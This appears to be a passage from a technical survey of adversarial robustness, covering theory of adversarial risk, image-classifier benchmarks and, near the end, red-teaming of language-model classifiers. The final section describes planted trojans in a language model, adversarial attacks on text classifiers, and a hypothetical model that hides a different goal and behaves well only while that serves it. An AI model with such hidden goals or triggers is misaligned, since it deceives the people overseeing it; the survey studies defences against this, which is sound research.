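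The first one-dimensional example meets this condition, although it has many optimal classifiers. Two equally common normal classes with equal variances meet it when ε is less than half the distance between their means. Nobody has a general method for checking the condition in more than one dimension.

Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, adds rates. Let the loss gap be the amount by which the adversarial loss exceeds its minimum, and the risk gap the same for the adversarial risk. The bounds depend on the distribution:

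- **The lowest adversarial risk is zero,** as for classes more than 2ε apart. The risk gap is at most the loss gap divided by φ(0), so for the logistic loss the adversarial risk is at most 1.44 times the adversarial loss.
- **Some optimal attack produces no near-ties,** so that the probability of class 1 at the attacked inputs always differs from 1/2 by at least α. The risk gap is at most a constant times the loss gap. For the hinge loss the constant is about 1.31/α.
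- **The adversarial Bayes classifiers are equivalent, but near-ties occur.** The bound is weaker and depends on how much probability an optimal attack puts near ties. For two normal classes it deteriorates as ε approaches half the distance between the means, and fails there.

The uniform example with label probabilities 1/4 and 3/4 fails the uniqueness condition. But if an empty interval at least 2ε wide separates its two halves, the best attack leaves the data unchanged. Then α is 1/4, and the risk gap is at most 5.2 times the hinge-loss gap.

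Other remedies work for every distribution. Li and Telgarsky keep the convex loss but choose the cut-off between the classes after training instead of fixing it at zero. For the logistic loss on a bounded domain, the risk gap at the best cut-off is at most about 1.22 times the square root of the loss gap. In the two-point example, a cut-off of −0.02 makes the prediction constant and halves the adversarial risk.

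The alternative is a non-convex loss. The ramp loss is 1 for negative scores and falls linearly to 0 at some positive score ρ. When both labels are equally likely, the average loss is 1 at a score of zero and 1/2 at scores beyond ±ρ, so keeping scores near zero has no benefit. Frank notes that the risk gap is then never larger than the loss gap. However, the loss is flat on badly misclassified inputs, so gradient descent can't learn from them.

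These theorems all assume two classes, an exact inner maximum, and a loss close to its minimum over all functions. Training a deep network may leave the loss well above that minimum, and then none of the theorems guarantees much.

### Attacking and refitting in turn

A training procedure can also fail to reach the minimum of a good objective. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) study a learner that repeatedly finds the worst attack on its current classifier and refits completely to the attacked inputs. The classifier is linear and is trained with the hinge loss and a penalty on the squared length of the weights. Attacks are bounded in the ℓ∞ norm. The features are independent given the label y, and feature i has mean yμᵢ.

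Consider a weak feature with mean 0.04y when ε = 0.1:

1. Suppose that its weight is positive. The attacker moves the feature against the label, and its mean becomes −0.06y.
2. The refitted classifier gives the feature a negative weight, because that is what fits the attacked data.
3. The attacker now moves the feature the other way, and its mean becomes 0.14y.
4. The next refit makes the weight positive, and the cycle starts again.

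Balcan and colleagues prove that the weight on feature i cannot keep its sign from one round to the next if |μᵢ| is at most ε. For data like those of Tsipras and colleagues, they also prove that the weights never converge if there are enough weak features, ε is more than twice the mean of each, and the penalty is strong enough. The weak features don't have to be normally distributed. In a simulation with 10,000 training examples, the resulting classifier classified every unaltered test input correctly but was robust on none of them.

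The game between attacker and learner has a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The attacker moves each weak feature by exactly its mean instead of by the full ε, so the feature has mean zero in both classes and the learner has no reason to use it. Balcan and colleagues prove that every equilibrium has the same classifier, with zero weight on every weak feature. Minimising the adversarial loss directly also gives these features zero weight, and this is easy for a linear classifier because a formula gives the worst attack.

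The usual training loop falls between these procedures because it takes one small step after each attack. For a linear classifier with a convex loss, this loop converges to the minimum of the adversarial loss if the steps are small enough and shrink over time. The cycling therefore results from refitting too far before attacking again. For deep networks the objective is not convex, so neither the proof of cycling nor the argument for convergence applies.

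### Guarantees for neural networks

Li and Telgarsky prove that adversarial training can succeed for networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Gradient descent adjusts only the hidden layer and minimises the adversarial logistic loss. Training stops once the weights have moved a set distance from their random starting values. With suitable choices of width, step size and number of steps, the adversarial loss approaches its minimum over all functions as the sample grows, and the adversarial risk does too if the best cut-off is used. The data can follow any distribution on a bounded domain, and the labels may be noisy.

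The main assumption is that training uses the exact worst attack on every example at every step. No known efficient algorithm finds it for a network, and Li and Telgarsky leave open whether PGD would be enough and whether early stopping is necessary. The theorem doesn't cover deeper networks or more than two classes.

The required sizes are impractical too. For inputs in the unit ball and an ℓ2 radius of 0.1, getting within 0.1 of the minimum loss takes about 10⁸ hidden units and 10⁹ examples, ignoring constants and logarithms, even if the target function has a complexity of only 1 by the paper's measure. The number of examples has to grow with the network's width because the proof's bound on overfitting under attack gets worse as width increases.

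Early stopping keeps the network close to its starting point, where it behaves almost like a linear classifier on fixed random features, so the theorem can't explain how adversarial training changes the features a network learns. Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, analyse these changes for a two-layer convolutional network and several classes. Their inputs contain robust features, which are sparse but resist perturbation, and non-robust features, which are dense but easy to perturb. They prove that ordinary gradient descent learns mainly the non-robust features, and that adversarial training strengthens the robust features and suppresses the non-robust ones. The proof assumes data built from exactly these two kinds of feature, and nobody has shown that photographs have this structure.

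Robust features in the lower layers are not enough to make a deep network robust. *Feature Purification* (2020), whose theory covers one layer, also experimented on deeper networks. It froze the lower layers at weights from adversarial training and trained the remaining layers on unaltered images. Robust accuracy was 0%, so the upper layers had learned to use the robust features in a fragile way.

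### When finding the robust classifier takes too long

*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) proves that, for some tasks, a modest sample is enough to identify a robust classifier, but no efficient statistical-query algorithm can find one. Gradient descent is roughly a statistical-query algorithm, since it uses the data through average gradients.

Such a task can arise if we replace the random function g in Nakkiran's second example with a pseudorandom function, which is quick to compute with a secret key but which no efficient algorithm can tell from a random function without the key. With a 128-bit key, about 200 labelled examples are enough to rule out every wrong key. A classifier with the key built in is small, fast and perfectly robust. Ordinary learning is trivial because the extra coordinate reveals the label. But learning a robust classifier from examples would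 amount to breaking the pseudorandom function, so any efficient training method has an adversarial risk of about 1/2.

This argument assumes that pseudorandom functions exist, as most cryptographers believe. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) constructs similar tasks from one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert, and from the problem of learning parities from noisy examples. All these tasks are designed to hide the robust signal. They prove that no efficient method can work for every distribution, but they are not evidence that the signal is also hidden in images.

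Limits on computation can also constrain the attacker. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) constructs a task and a classifier for which small harmful perturbations exist, but an efficient attacker cannot find them without breaking standard cryptography. Adversarial risk counts every allowed perturbation, including those no real attacker could find, so it can overstate the danger.

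### Efficient learning of half-spaces

Efficient robust learning is possible for some distributions. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (Lange and Vasilyan, 2025) gives an algorithm that allows arbitrary labels but assumes that the logarithm of the input density is concave, that the inputs have mean zero and variance 1 in every direction, and that extreme values are about as rare as for a normal distribution. Let opt be the lowest standard risk of any half-space, meaning a linear classifier with any threshold, and let a be the accuracy that the user wants. The algorithm returns a classifier with standard risk at most opt + O(a) and boundary susceptibility O(ε + a) against an ℓ2 attacker, so its adversarial risk is at most opt + O(ε + a).

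Any half-space has a susceptibility of order ε on such data, but finding the best half-space is slow. The standard shortcut is to fit a polynomial and use its sign as the prediction, but the resulting classifier can be very fragile. For example, the sign of the product of 100 standard normal coordinates changes whenever one coordinate changes sign. About 55% of inputs have a coordinate within 0.01 of zero, whereas only 0.8% are within 0.01 of the boundary of a half-space when that boundary passes through the origin.

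Lange and Vasilyan therefore change the shortcut:

1. Fit a polynomial to the labels, requiring that random noise in the input seldom changes its output much.
2. Turn the polynomial into predictions with a threshold. One threshold may not give low error and low noise sensitivity at once, so the algorithm cuts the space into four regions along a random direction and uses a different threshold in each.
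3. At each input, estimate how often random noise changes the prediction, and switch the prediction if this happens too often.

The local polynomial method in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* attains the best possible rates for its family of distributions without searching for an attack at any step. On data this regular, enough smoothing can replace the inner maximisation of adversarial training.

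The running time and the sample size are both about d^(1/a²), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. This is polynomial in d for a fixed a, but with d = 100 and a = 0.1 it is about 10²⁰⁰. Statistical-query algorithms cannot do much better, even without the robustness requirement.

Accepting a larger error makes the problem much easier. *Proper Agnostic Learning of Affine Halfspaces under Log-Concave Marginals* (2026) gives an algorithm that finds a half-space with standard risk at most C·opt + a, for a constant C, in time polynomial in d and 1/a. Because the output is a half-space, its susceptibility is of order ε on data scaled as above. The guarantee is useful only when opt, the standard risk of the best half-space, is small.

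A log-concave density has a single peak, so these results exclude inputs that form separate clusters, as image classes appear to. Głuch and Urbanke cover the clustered case for an ℓ2 attacker, starting from any accurate classifier f and a supply of unlabelled inputs. They divide the space into random cells and label each cell with the class that f most often predicts for the data in it. If the classes are far enough apart, no cell contains both, and most inputs lie too far from a cell boundary for an attacker to push them across it. The adversarial risk is then at most twice the standard risk of f plus a term of order α, where the user chooses α.

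The required distance between the classes is about dε/α. For images with d = 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1, an ℓ2 radius of ε = 0.1 and α = 0.1, this distance is about 3,000, but two images can be at most about 55 apart. If the data lie on a low-dimensional surface, its dimension replaces d. With an estimated 35 dimensions for CIFAR-10, the required distance falls to about 35, which is still more than half the maximum possible distance.

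## Experiments on image classifiers

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training has raised robust accuracy from about zero to 75%. Nobody can check every allowed alteration of an image, so researchers estimate robust accuracy by attacking a fixed set of test images. The usual test is AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists them as APGD-CE, APGD-DLR, FAB and Square Attack. The first two are versions of PGD that set their own step size, FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction, and Square Attack tries random square patches and needs only the network's output.

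### Accuracy with and without an attack

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared ordinary networks with 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of AutoAttack results. The newest of these models date from 2024. The most robust CIFAR-10 model, a large convolutional network (WideResNet-94-16) modified by a method called MeanSparse, has a standard accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28% against ℓ∞ attacks with ε = 8/255. The 2026 training methods described below reach a robust accuracy of only about 52% to 56%, but they use smaller networks and only the original 50,000 training images.

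The table gives averages over all the models. The last column shows the average loss of standard accuracy compared with an ordinary network of the same architecture, for the 90 models for which Bunzel found such a network.

| Dataset | Attack | Models | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 4.0 points |
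| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, ε = 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The losses are only rough estimates of how much adversarial training lowers accuracy. The ordinary accuracies come from published results for each architecture, while many of the robust models were trained on extra images. If both kinds of model were trained on the same data, the loss could well be larger.

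Progress on ImageNet has been quick. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) reported a record robust accuracy of 38.61% at ε = 4/255, for a transformer with a standard accuracy of 74.36%. The average robust accuracy of the models in Bunzel's survey is now 8 points higher. The ten most robust ImageNet models have an average standard accuracy of 77.9%.

### Why such large gains fit the theory

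Where two classes cross smoothly, moving the boundary away from a Bayes classifier lowers the adversarial risk only by an amount of order ε². The reductions on CIFAR-10 are far larger. The table splits the adversarial risk of four networks at ε = 8/255 into standard risk and boundary error, although the networks were not all tested with the same attacks.

| Network | Standard risk | Boundary error | Adversarial risk |
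|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-training (Carmon and colleagues) | 3.6% | 96.4% | 100% |
| Adversarial training, 2017 (Mądry and colleagues) | 12.7% | 40.3% | 53.0% |
| Adversarial training, 2024 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 6.3% | 20.0% | 26.3% |
| Most robust model in the survey (Bunzel) | 6.4% | 18.3% | 24.7% |

CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a classifier that always gives the same answer has an adversarial risk of 90%. The ordinary network does even worse under attack. It therefore starts far from the adversarial Bayes classifier, which leaves a lot of room for adversarial training to reduce its risk.

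The ordinary network's decision boundary passes within 8/255 of practically every test image, but the data do not seem to require this, since the closest training images from different classes are nearly seven times that far apart. Ordinary training fixes the predictions at the training images but places almost no constraint on where the boundary lies between them. As a result, many classifiers with similar standard risk differ greatly in adversarial risk, which is one of the cases where the theory allows gains much larger than ε².

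The move still reduces accuracy somewhat, either because some images lie closer to another class than the sample suggests or because the learner fails to find the best boundary. The accuracy figures alone are not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

### Model size, computation and synthetic data

Much of the progress since 2017 has come from larger networks and more training images. Bartoldson and colleagues measured the effect of each by training eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million synthetic images. They used seven image generators of different quality, and measured quality by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images (lower is better). For images of a given quality, they fitted the test loss under attack with the formula

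loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. In one version of the fit, B and E also depend on FID.

When the training images are good, extra computation is best used to increase network size (N) and the amount of training data (D) at about the same rate. Most of it should go into a larger network if the images are of the worst quality, because additional poor images help little. By this standard, the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters and a robust accuracy of 70.69%, was too large for its training set. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more data with the same amount of computation, reached 71.59%.

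Their best network, a WideResNet-94-16 trained on 500 million samples, reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% standard accuracy. Another network, trained without any original CIFAR-10 images, reached 71.7% robust accuracy. The synthetic images must therefore resemble real ones closely enough for robustness to carry over.

The fitted formula also predicts diminishing returns from more computation. For one of the better generators, the predicted loss is 0.61 after 10²⁵ operations, which is thousands of times the computation used for the best network. Unlimited computation would lower the loss only to 0.56, or to 0.48 with perfect synthetic images. These limits come from one family of networks on one dataset, so a better architecture or training method might get below them. Such a method would also save a lot of computation, since each training step with the usual ten-step attack takes about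 nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

### How far training moves the boundary

Robust accuracy shows whether the boundary is out of an attack's reach, but not how far it has moved. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured the distance directly on MNIST:

1. Take a test image and a direction, such as the direction of an attack on an ordinary network.
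2. Move along that direction in small steps until the ordinary network's prediction changes, and record the ℓ2 distance.
3. Do the same for a second network, along the same direction.
4. Take the difference between the two distances, ignoring its sign, and average over the test images.

In the attack direction, the ordinary network's boundary was on average 1.64 from the image. The boundaries of two ordinary networks differed by 0.32 in this direction, and the difference rose to 0.63 when the second network was adversarially trained. The difference also rose in random directions and toward the nearest test image from another class.

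The attack in this experiment had an ℓ2 norm of 5, more than twice the 2.27 typically needed to cross both networks' decision boundaries. Most attacks computed on the ordinary network could therefore still fool the adversarially trained one. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adversarial training had left the boundary in roughly the same place and had mainly made the gradients less useful to attacks, which is called gradient masking. A network like this does well against attacks computed from its own gradients without being much more robust.

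These results are about an early form of adversarial training. Training against multi-step attacks must move the boundary farther, because its gains persist under AutoAttack, which includes an attack that doesn't use gradients. The method behind these results also ignores the sign of the difference, so a boundary that has moved towards an image counts the same as one that has moved away.

### Perturbations that change the true class

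Moving the decision boundary away from a training image can push it past the point where the true class changes. The classifier then gives the old class to images between that point and the boundary, though people would put them in a new class. These errors count only towards error-region risk.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* measured it on MNIST. The attack described earlier, which moves a digit towards the closest digit of another class, altered 100 test images for each norm and radius. One of the researchers also edited 50 images by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw it gave the digit the same new label.

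| Alteration | Images whose label changed |
|---|---|
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.4, by hand | 88% |
| ℓ0 (about 25 pixels changed), automatic | 55% |

Networks were then compared with the human labels on images whose human labels had changed. At ε = 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with people on 33% of these images, and a network adversarially trained at that radius agreed on none. The samples are small, but other robust models also did worse than the ordinary network. Among networks trained at radii from 0 to 0.4, agreement with people fell as the training radius grew. Even a network trained at 0.2 did worse than an ordinary one on images altered by 0.3 or more.

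A network with certified robustness can still keep an image's original label after the image has changed enough that people label it differently. One network was certified to keep the original label on at least 87% of MNIST test images for every perturbation up to ε = 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered images, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. It agreed with people on 12% of the hand-edited images.

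A simplified model in the same paper shows how a network this insensitive can still classify unaltered digits correctly. One feature, equal to 1/2 or −1/2, determines the true class. A second feature, equal to 1 or −1, is almost unrelated to the class in general but nearly always matches it in a cleaned-up dataset. A classifier that uses only the second feature is accurate on the dataset, and no ℓ∞ change below 1 can alter its prediction. But a change slightly larger than 1/2 can reverse the first feature, and with it the true class, while the prediction stays the same. MNIST digits are centred and straightened, so they probably contain such shortcuts. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST but would be a poor one for handwriting in general.

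If this explanation is right, removing the shortcuts should help. Training against an attacker that also shifts and rotates the digits made networks agree with people more often, though at large radii they still agreed less often than an ordinary network did.

Similar changes occur in photographs at the standard radius. AutoAttack fooled the best network of Bartoldson and colleagues on 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 classified the altered images. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people gave the same wrong label as the network, often because the altered image clearly showed an object of that class.

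Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. This figure is probably a little too high, because the correction removes only images the network got wrong. Some of the altered images it classified "correctly" may also have changed class, and they still count as successes.

### Training for one norm and testing with another

Robustness in one norm doesn't guarantee robustness in another, because the sets of allowed changes differ. An ℓ2 attacker with a radius of 0.5 can change a single pixel value by 0.5, about 16 times the usual ℓ∞ limit on CIFAR-10. An ℓ∞ attacker can change all the values at once, but each only slightly.

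Training for one norm can even increase the risk under another. In the earlier example with one strong feature and a hundred weak ones, the best linear classifier against an ℓ∞ attacker drops all the weak features. An ℓ2 attacker with radius 0.5 has a much harder time against a classifier that uses them:

| Classifier | Risk under ℓ∞ attack, ε = 0.2 | Risk under ℓ2 attack, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
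| Bayes classifier, using all 101 features | 0.489 | 0.096 |
| Strong feature only | 0.212 | 0.309 |

Dropping the weak features more than halves the risk under the ℓ∞ attack but more than triples it under the ℓ2 attack. The ℓ2 attacker has to spread its limited change over many weak features, so using them makes the classifier safer against this attack.

The MNIST experiments showed a related effect when changes to an image altered its true class. On digits that people relabelled after an ℓ0 change, an ordinary network's predictions matched the new labels 80% of the time. The match rate was 56% for a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks and 27% for one trained against ℓ2 attacks, although neither had been trained against ℓ0 changes.

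How well robustness carries over to attacks not used in training also depends on the network. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) found in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* that, on ImageNet, small changes to the architecture and training scheme improved robustness to the ℓ∞ attacks used in training, and improved it even more for other kinds of attack. The most important change was to use a few convolutional layers in place of the layer that cuts an image into patches. A network trained for one norm is therefore not always weak under another, but checking this requires a separate test.

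### Inherited labels and robust overfitting

When adversarial training runs for too long, accuracy on attacked test images often falls while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. This is called robust overfitting. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, attribute it to labels that attacked images inherit from the originals.

Suppose everyone would call an image a cat, but after an attack one person in ten would call it a dog. Adversarial training still labels the attacked image "cat". If we asked one random person to label each of many such images, about a tenth of their labels would differ from the training labels. Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound on this label noise, assuming that label probabilities change smoothly with the image. When the attack radius ε is small, the bound grows with ε and with the ambiguity of the original images.

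Several experiments fit this account:

- An ordinary network trained on a fixed set of attacked images also overfitted when the attack radius was large, so overfitting does not require repeated attacks on a changing network.
- Random noise of up to 80/255 did not cause overfitting, although it reduced accuracy by a similar amount. Such noise makes an image harder to recognise but does not push it towards another class.
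- Overfitting was weaker at small attack radii and on images that other networks classified with high confidence.

The proposed remedy is to train an adversarially robust network, then use its predictions to soften the labels for a second network. Each new label is a weighted mixture of the first network's prediction and the inherited label, with the weights chosen on held-out data. The table shows a small residual network's accuracy under AutoAttack at its best point during training and at the end.

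| Dataset | Inherited labels, best → end | Softened labels, best → end |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.35% → 41.42% | 49.05% → 48.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.79% → 19.75% | 26.36% → 26.24% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 17.20% → 15.40% | 18.29% → 18.39% |

The remedy almost eliminates robust overfitting and slightly raises the best accuracy. This result supports the remedy more than the explanation, because softer labels discourage a network from memorising individual images whether or not the original labels were wrong. The benchmark also scores attacked test images by their inherited labels, so those labels are correct by its definition. The harm is more likely to come from fitting labels that contain no information about how new images behave under attack.

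### Limiting the effect of hard images

Softening every label in the same way may be unnecessary if only some images cause the damage. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ranked CIFAR-10 training images by how often a network misclassified them during training. They then continued adversarial training without either the 10,000 hardest images or the 10,000 easiest.

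| Training images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Removing a fifth of the training data made the network more robust, but less accurate on unaltered images. The network seems able to fit the hardest images under attack only by memorising them. It classified up to 100% of the 5,000 hardest images correctly under attack when they were in the training set, but almost none when they were not. Replacing these images' labels with random ones made little difference to robust accuracy on the test set.

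Adversarial training on the 10,000 hardest images alone gave a robust accuracy of 8.68%, below the 10% expected from guessing, while the 10,000 easiest gave 39.56%. Ordinary training did about equally well on either set, with standard accuracies of 77.60% and 78.46%. The hard images therefore contain useful information, but very little of it remains useful under attack.

Lee and colleagues also prove, in a simplified model, that adding hard images lowers robust accuracy. The proof assumes that hard images share no robust features with other images, which is most of what needs explaining, so the experiments are stronger evidence.

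Deleting images requires a cut-off, and the best one varies with the dataset and the radius. Lee and colleagues instead reduce the confidence of each label in proportion to the image's difficulty. Their method leaves the easiest image's label unchanged and moves the most probability from the hardest image's label to the other classes. On CIFAR-10 this raised robust accuracy to 54.03% and left standard accuracy almost unchanged at 87.13%. Spreading the same total smoothing evenly over all images gave a robust accuracy of only 51.99%, so the improvement depends on which labels the method softens.

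Another approach is to attack some training images less strongly. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied images that the network classifies correctly but misclassifies under an attack with a tenth of the usual radius. Reducing the training attack on these images to that smaller radius, or to zero, hardly affected the network's robustness, and a suitable reduction improved its standard accuracy. Weakening the attack on all the other images instead made the network much less robust.

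One possible reason is that protecting some images exposes others to attack. To protect an image that lies almost on the decision boundary, training must move the boundary away from it by nearly the full attack radius. If images from another class lie on the other side, this makes about as many inputs vulnerable as it protects, and the model may misclassify some of them even without an attack.

Wang and colleagues apply the weaker attack to two slightly different versions of each image and blend the results. They train the network to make its prediction for the blend match the same blend of its predictions for the two unattacked versions. With a small residual network on CIFAR-10, combining the weaker attack with this blending raised standard accuracy from 82.92% to 83.69% and robust accuracy from 46.74% to 47.94%, averaged over three runs.

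Among earlier methods, GAIRAT and MAIL give images near the decision boundary more weight in training, while MMA and TE reduce the weight of these images or the strength of the attack on them. Wang and colleagues collected CIFAR-10 results for all four and added their own method to ReBAT, a strong existing method.

| Method | Treatment of images near the boundary | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
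|---|---|---|---|
| GAIRAT | More emphasis | 78.70% | 37.70% |
| MAIL | More emphasis | 79.50% | 39.60% |
| MMA | Less emphasis | 85.50% | 37.20% |
| TE | Less emphasis | 82.04% | 50.12% |
| ReBAT | Not specifically targeted | 82.09% | 50.72% |
| ReBAT with robust alignment | Less emphasis | 82.76% | 51.65% |

These numbers come from different papers, so small differences mean little. Both methods that emphasise images near the boundary do badly under AutoAttack, but so does MMA, which emphasises them less, so reducing the emphasis isn't enough by itself. The 2026 remedies gain one or two points over the methods they build on, far less than larger networks and synthetic images have added.

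### What a benchmark gain shows

The attacks in the benchmark resemble those in training. A CIFAR-10 network is typically trained against ten-step PGD attacks within an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. AutoAttack searches the same set of changes, and two of its four attacks are improved versions of PGD. A high score shows that the protection extends to new images and to a more thorough search, but it is weak evidence of protection against changes outside that set.

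Even within the same perturbation set, a better attack can lower measured robust accuracy. *Auto-ART* reports that tests of more than 50 published defences with AutoAttack often found that the original papers had overstated robust accuracy by more than 10 points. The problem persists in the difficulty-based smoothing of Lee and colleagues. On SVHN, their method raised accuracy under PGD from 52.88% to 76.53%, but only from 35.20% to 42.01% under a stronger attack similar in purpose to AutoAttack. Most of the apparent gain was therefore specific to PGD's way of searching for attacks.

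The choice of attack matters less for standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The networks of Bartoldson and colleagues scored only about one point higher against a 40-step PGD attack than against AutoAttack, so weak attacks probably don't account for much of the rise from zero to 75%.

Protection can end abruptly outside the training radius. MNIST networks trained at ε = 0.3 have very little robustness at ε = 0.4, although they still tend to miss real changes of class at larger radii. The benchmark score doesn't measure robustness to an attacker who hides part of the object instead of adjusting every pixel slightly, and the earlier mask experiments showed that adversarial training on a small sample can raise the risk from such attacks.

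## Experiments on language models and game-playing systems

An attacker who can change each pixel of a photograph by at most 8/255 can produce only images close to the original, but one who writes to a chatbot or plays Go against a program can choose almost any input. The distance between two texts is also a poor measure of how much their meanings differ, since adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while translation can change every word and preserve it. Researchers therefore have no agreed attack radius for text or games.

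Adversarial risk is not a useful measure without a radius, because if the attacker can replace any input with any other, a single failure anywhere raises the error-region risk to 1. Experiments instead measure how often a particular attack succeeds, how long people take to find a failure, or how much computation an attack needs. These measures all depend on who attacks and how, so using them to predict safety requires assumptions about the distribution of future attacks.

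### Adversarial training as importance sampling

One argument for adversarial training in this setting is that it works as importance sampling, which estimates an average by sampling rare but influential cases more often than they naturally occur. Suppose that a model fails catastrophically in one episode in a million, with a loss of a million units, and that every other episode has zero loss. The average loss is then 1 unit per episode. A random sample of 10,000 episodes has a 99% chance of containing no failures, and its estimate of the average loss has a standard deviation of 10. If an adversary raises the share of failures to 1% and each failure is weighted by 1/10,000 to compensate, the expected estimate is still 1, but its standard deviation falls to 0.1, which gives training a usable signal about the failure.

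The argument assumes that the worst outcomes are much further from the typical one than the best outcomes are. If a model could also do something exceptionally good, such as warning its developers about another AI system's dangerous plan, the same reasoning would favour oversampling those opportunities. The argument also assumes that the adversary covers all the failures, because a failure it never produces contributes nothing to the loss. Practical training loops usually leave out the importance weights, so they minimise the loss on the adversary's distribution rather than the real one.

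What an adversarial example has to do depends on the fault:

| Fault | Use of an adversarial example | Must the failure be serious? |
|---|---|---|
| The model relies on a pattern that happens to accompany the right answer in the training data | It separates the pattern from the right answer | No |
| The model has a different goal and behaves well only while that serves the goal | It imitates a situation where misbehaving would pay, so that developers can see the fault | No |
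| Certain inputs make the model serve an attacker | It shows developers which inputs do this | Yes |
| The model lacks an ability, such as recognising an oncoming car | It shows where the ability is missing | Yes |

The method works for the second fault only if the model cannot tell the imitation from the real situation. For the last two, developers have limited time and care most about the most harmful failures.

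### Whether training adds failures as well as removing them

Training on known failures might remove them but create others that nobody has looked for. As when a classifier's decision boundary moves, training helps only if it prevents more attacks than it makes possible, and nobody can count either for text. In image models, robustness in one norm doesn't always carry over to another, which is one reason to doubt that adversarial training reduces the total number of adversarial examples.

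An early experiment measured this indirectly. In 2022, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, trained a classifier to reject any continuation of a story that injures a character. A failure was an injurious continuation that the classifier accepted. Starting from a baseline classifier, they added three kinds of adversarial example in turn:

1. 1,492 examples that contractors wrote by hand
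2. 12,514 automatic paraphrases of such examples
3. 4,904 examples that contractors wrote with a tool, which highlighted influential words and suggested replacements.

They kept the training set at 166,210 examples throughout by removing ordinary ones. The table shows the average time contractors then needed to find a failure, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Attack | Baseline classifier | After all three rounds |
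|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 44 minutes (31 to 67) |
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12 to 14) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) |

Adversarial training made failures about twice as hard to find but did not eliminate them. The versions of the classifier showed no difference on ordinary test data, because each missed only two or three of 2,447 injurious continuations.

The examples that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on earlier classifiers. Most of the remaining failures therefore existed before adversarial training, which is evidence that training didn't create them. However, the contractors searched for these examples the same way they had when producing the training data. When the researchers attacked the classifier using other heuristics, they found more blatant failures than the contractors had.

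In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) adversarially trained an ImageNet classifier within a norm ball and tested it on 18 kinds of attack that the training had not used. Most of the versions they saved during training were less robust to these attacks than the network had been at the start.

They also planted trojans, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, in a language model with 7 billion parameters. Further training without the triggers sometimes strengthened the model's trojan behaviour. This happened with both random and adversarial perturbations, so the adversarial attacks cannot be the only cause.

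Their proposed remedy, latent adversarial training, perturbs the activations in a hidden layer instead of the input. If f computes the hidden layer and g computes the output from it, the loss for an input x with label y is

the maximum, over changes δ of size at most ε, of L(g(f(x) + δ), y).

Attacking a hidden layer may trigger a failure even if nobody knows an input that would. On images and text, training against these attacks usually gave a better tradeoff between ordinary and robust performance than training against input attacks. But in one of the two trojan-removal experiments on the language model, attacking the input embeddings worked better. Casper and colleagues chose the layer by hand for each task, and in preliminary tests a bad choice made the method worse than ordinary adversarial training.

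### How attack and defence scale

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) measured how much attackers and defenders each gain from using more computation. They turned language models of many sizes into classifiers for tasks such as spam detection. The attacks added a short string to each text, and the researchers checked samples to make sure the string did not change the correct label.

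Larger models were not always harder to attack. On film reviews, the attack success rate fell from almost 100% for the smallest model in one family to under 20% for the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million.

Adversarial training improved robustness at every model size. Each round consisted of attacking 200 new examples and training the model on a mixture of 1,000 attacked and ordinary examples. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation than smaller ones to reach a given level of robustness.

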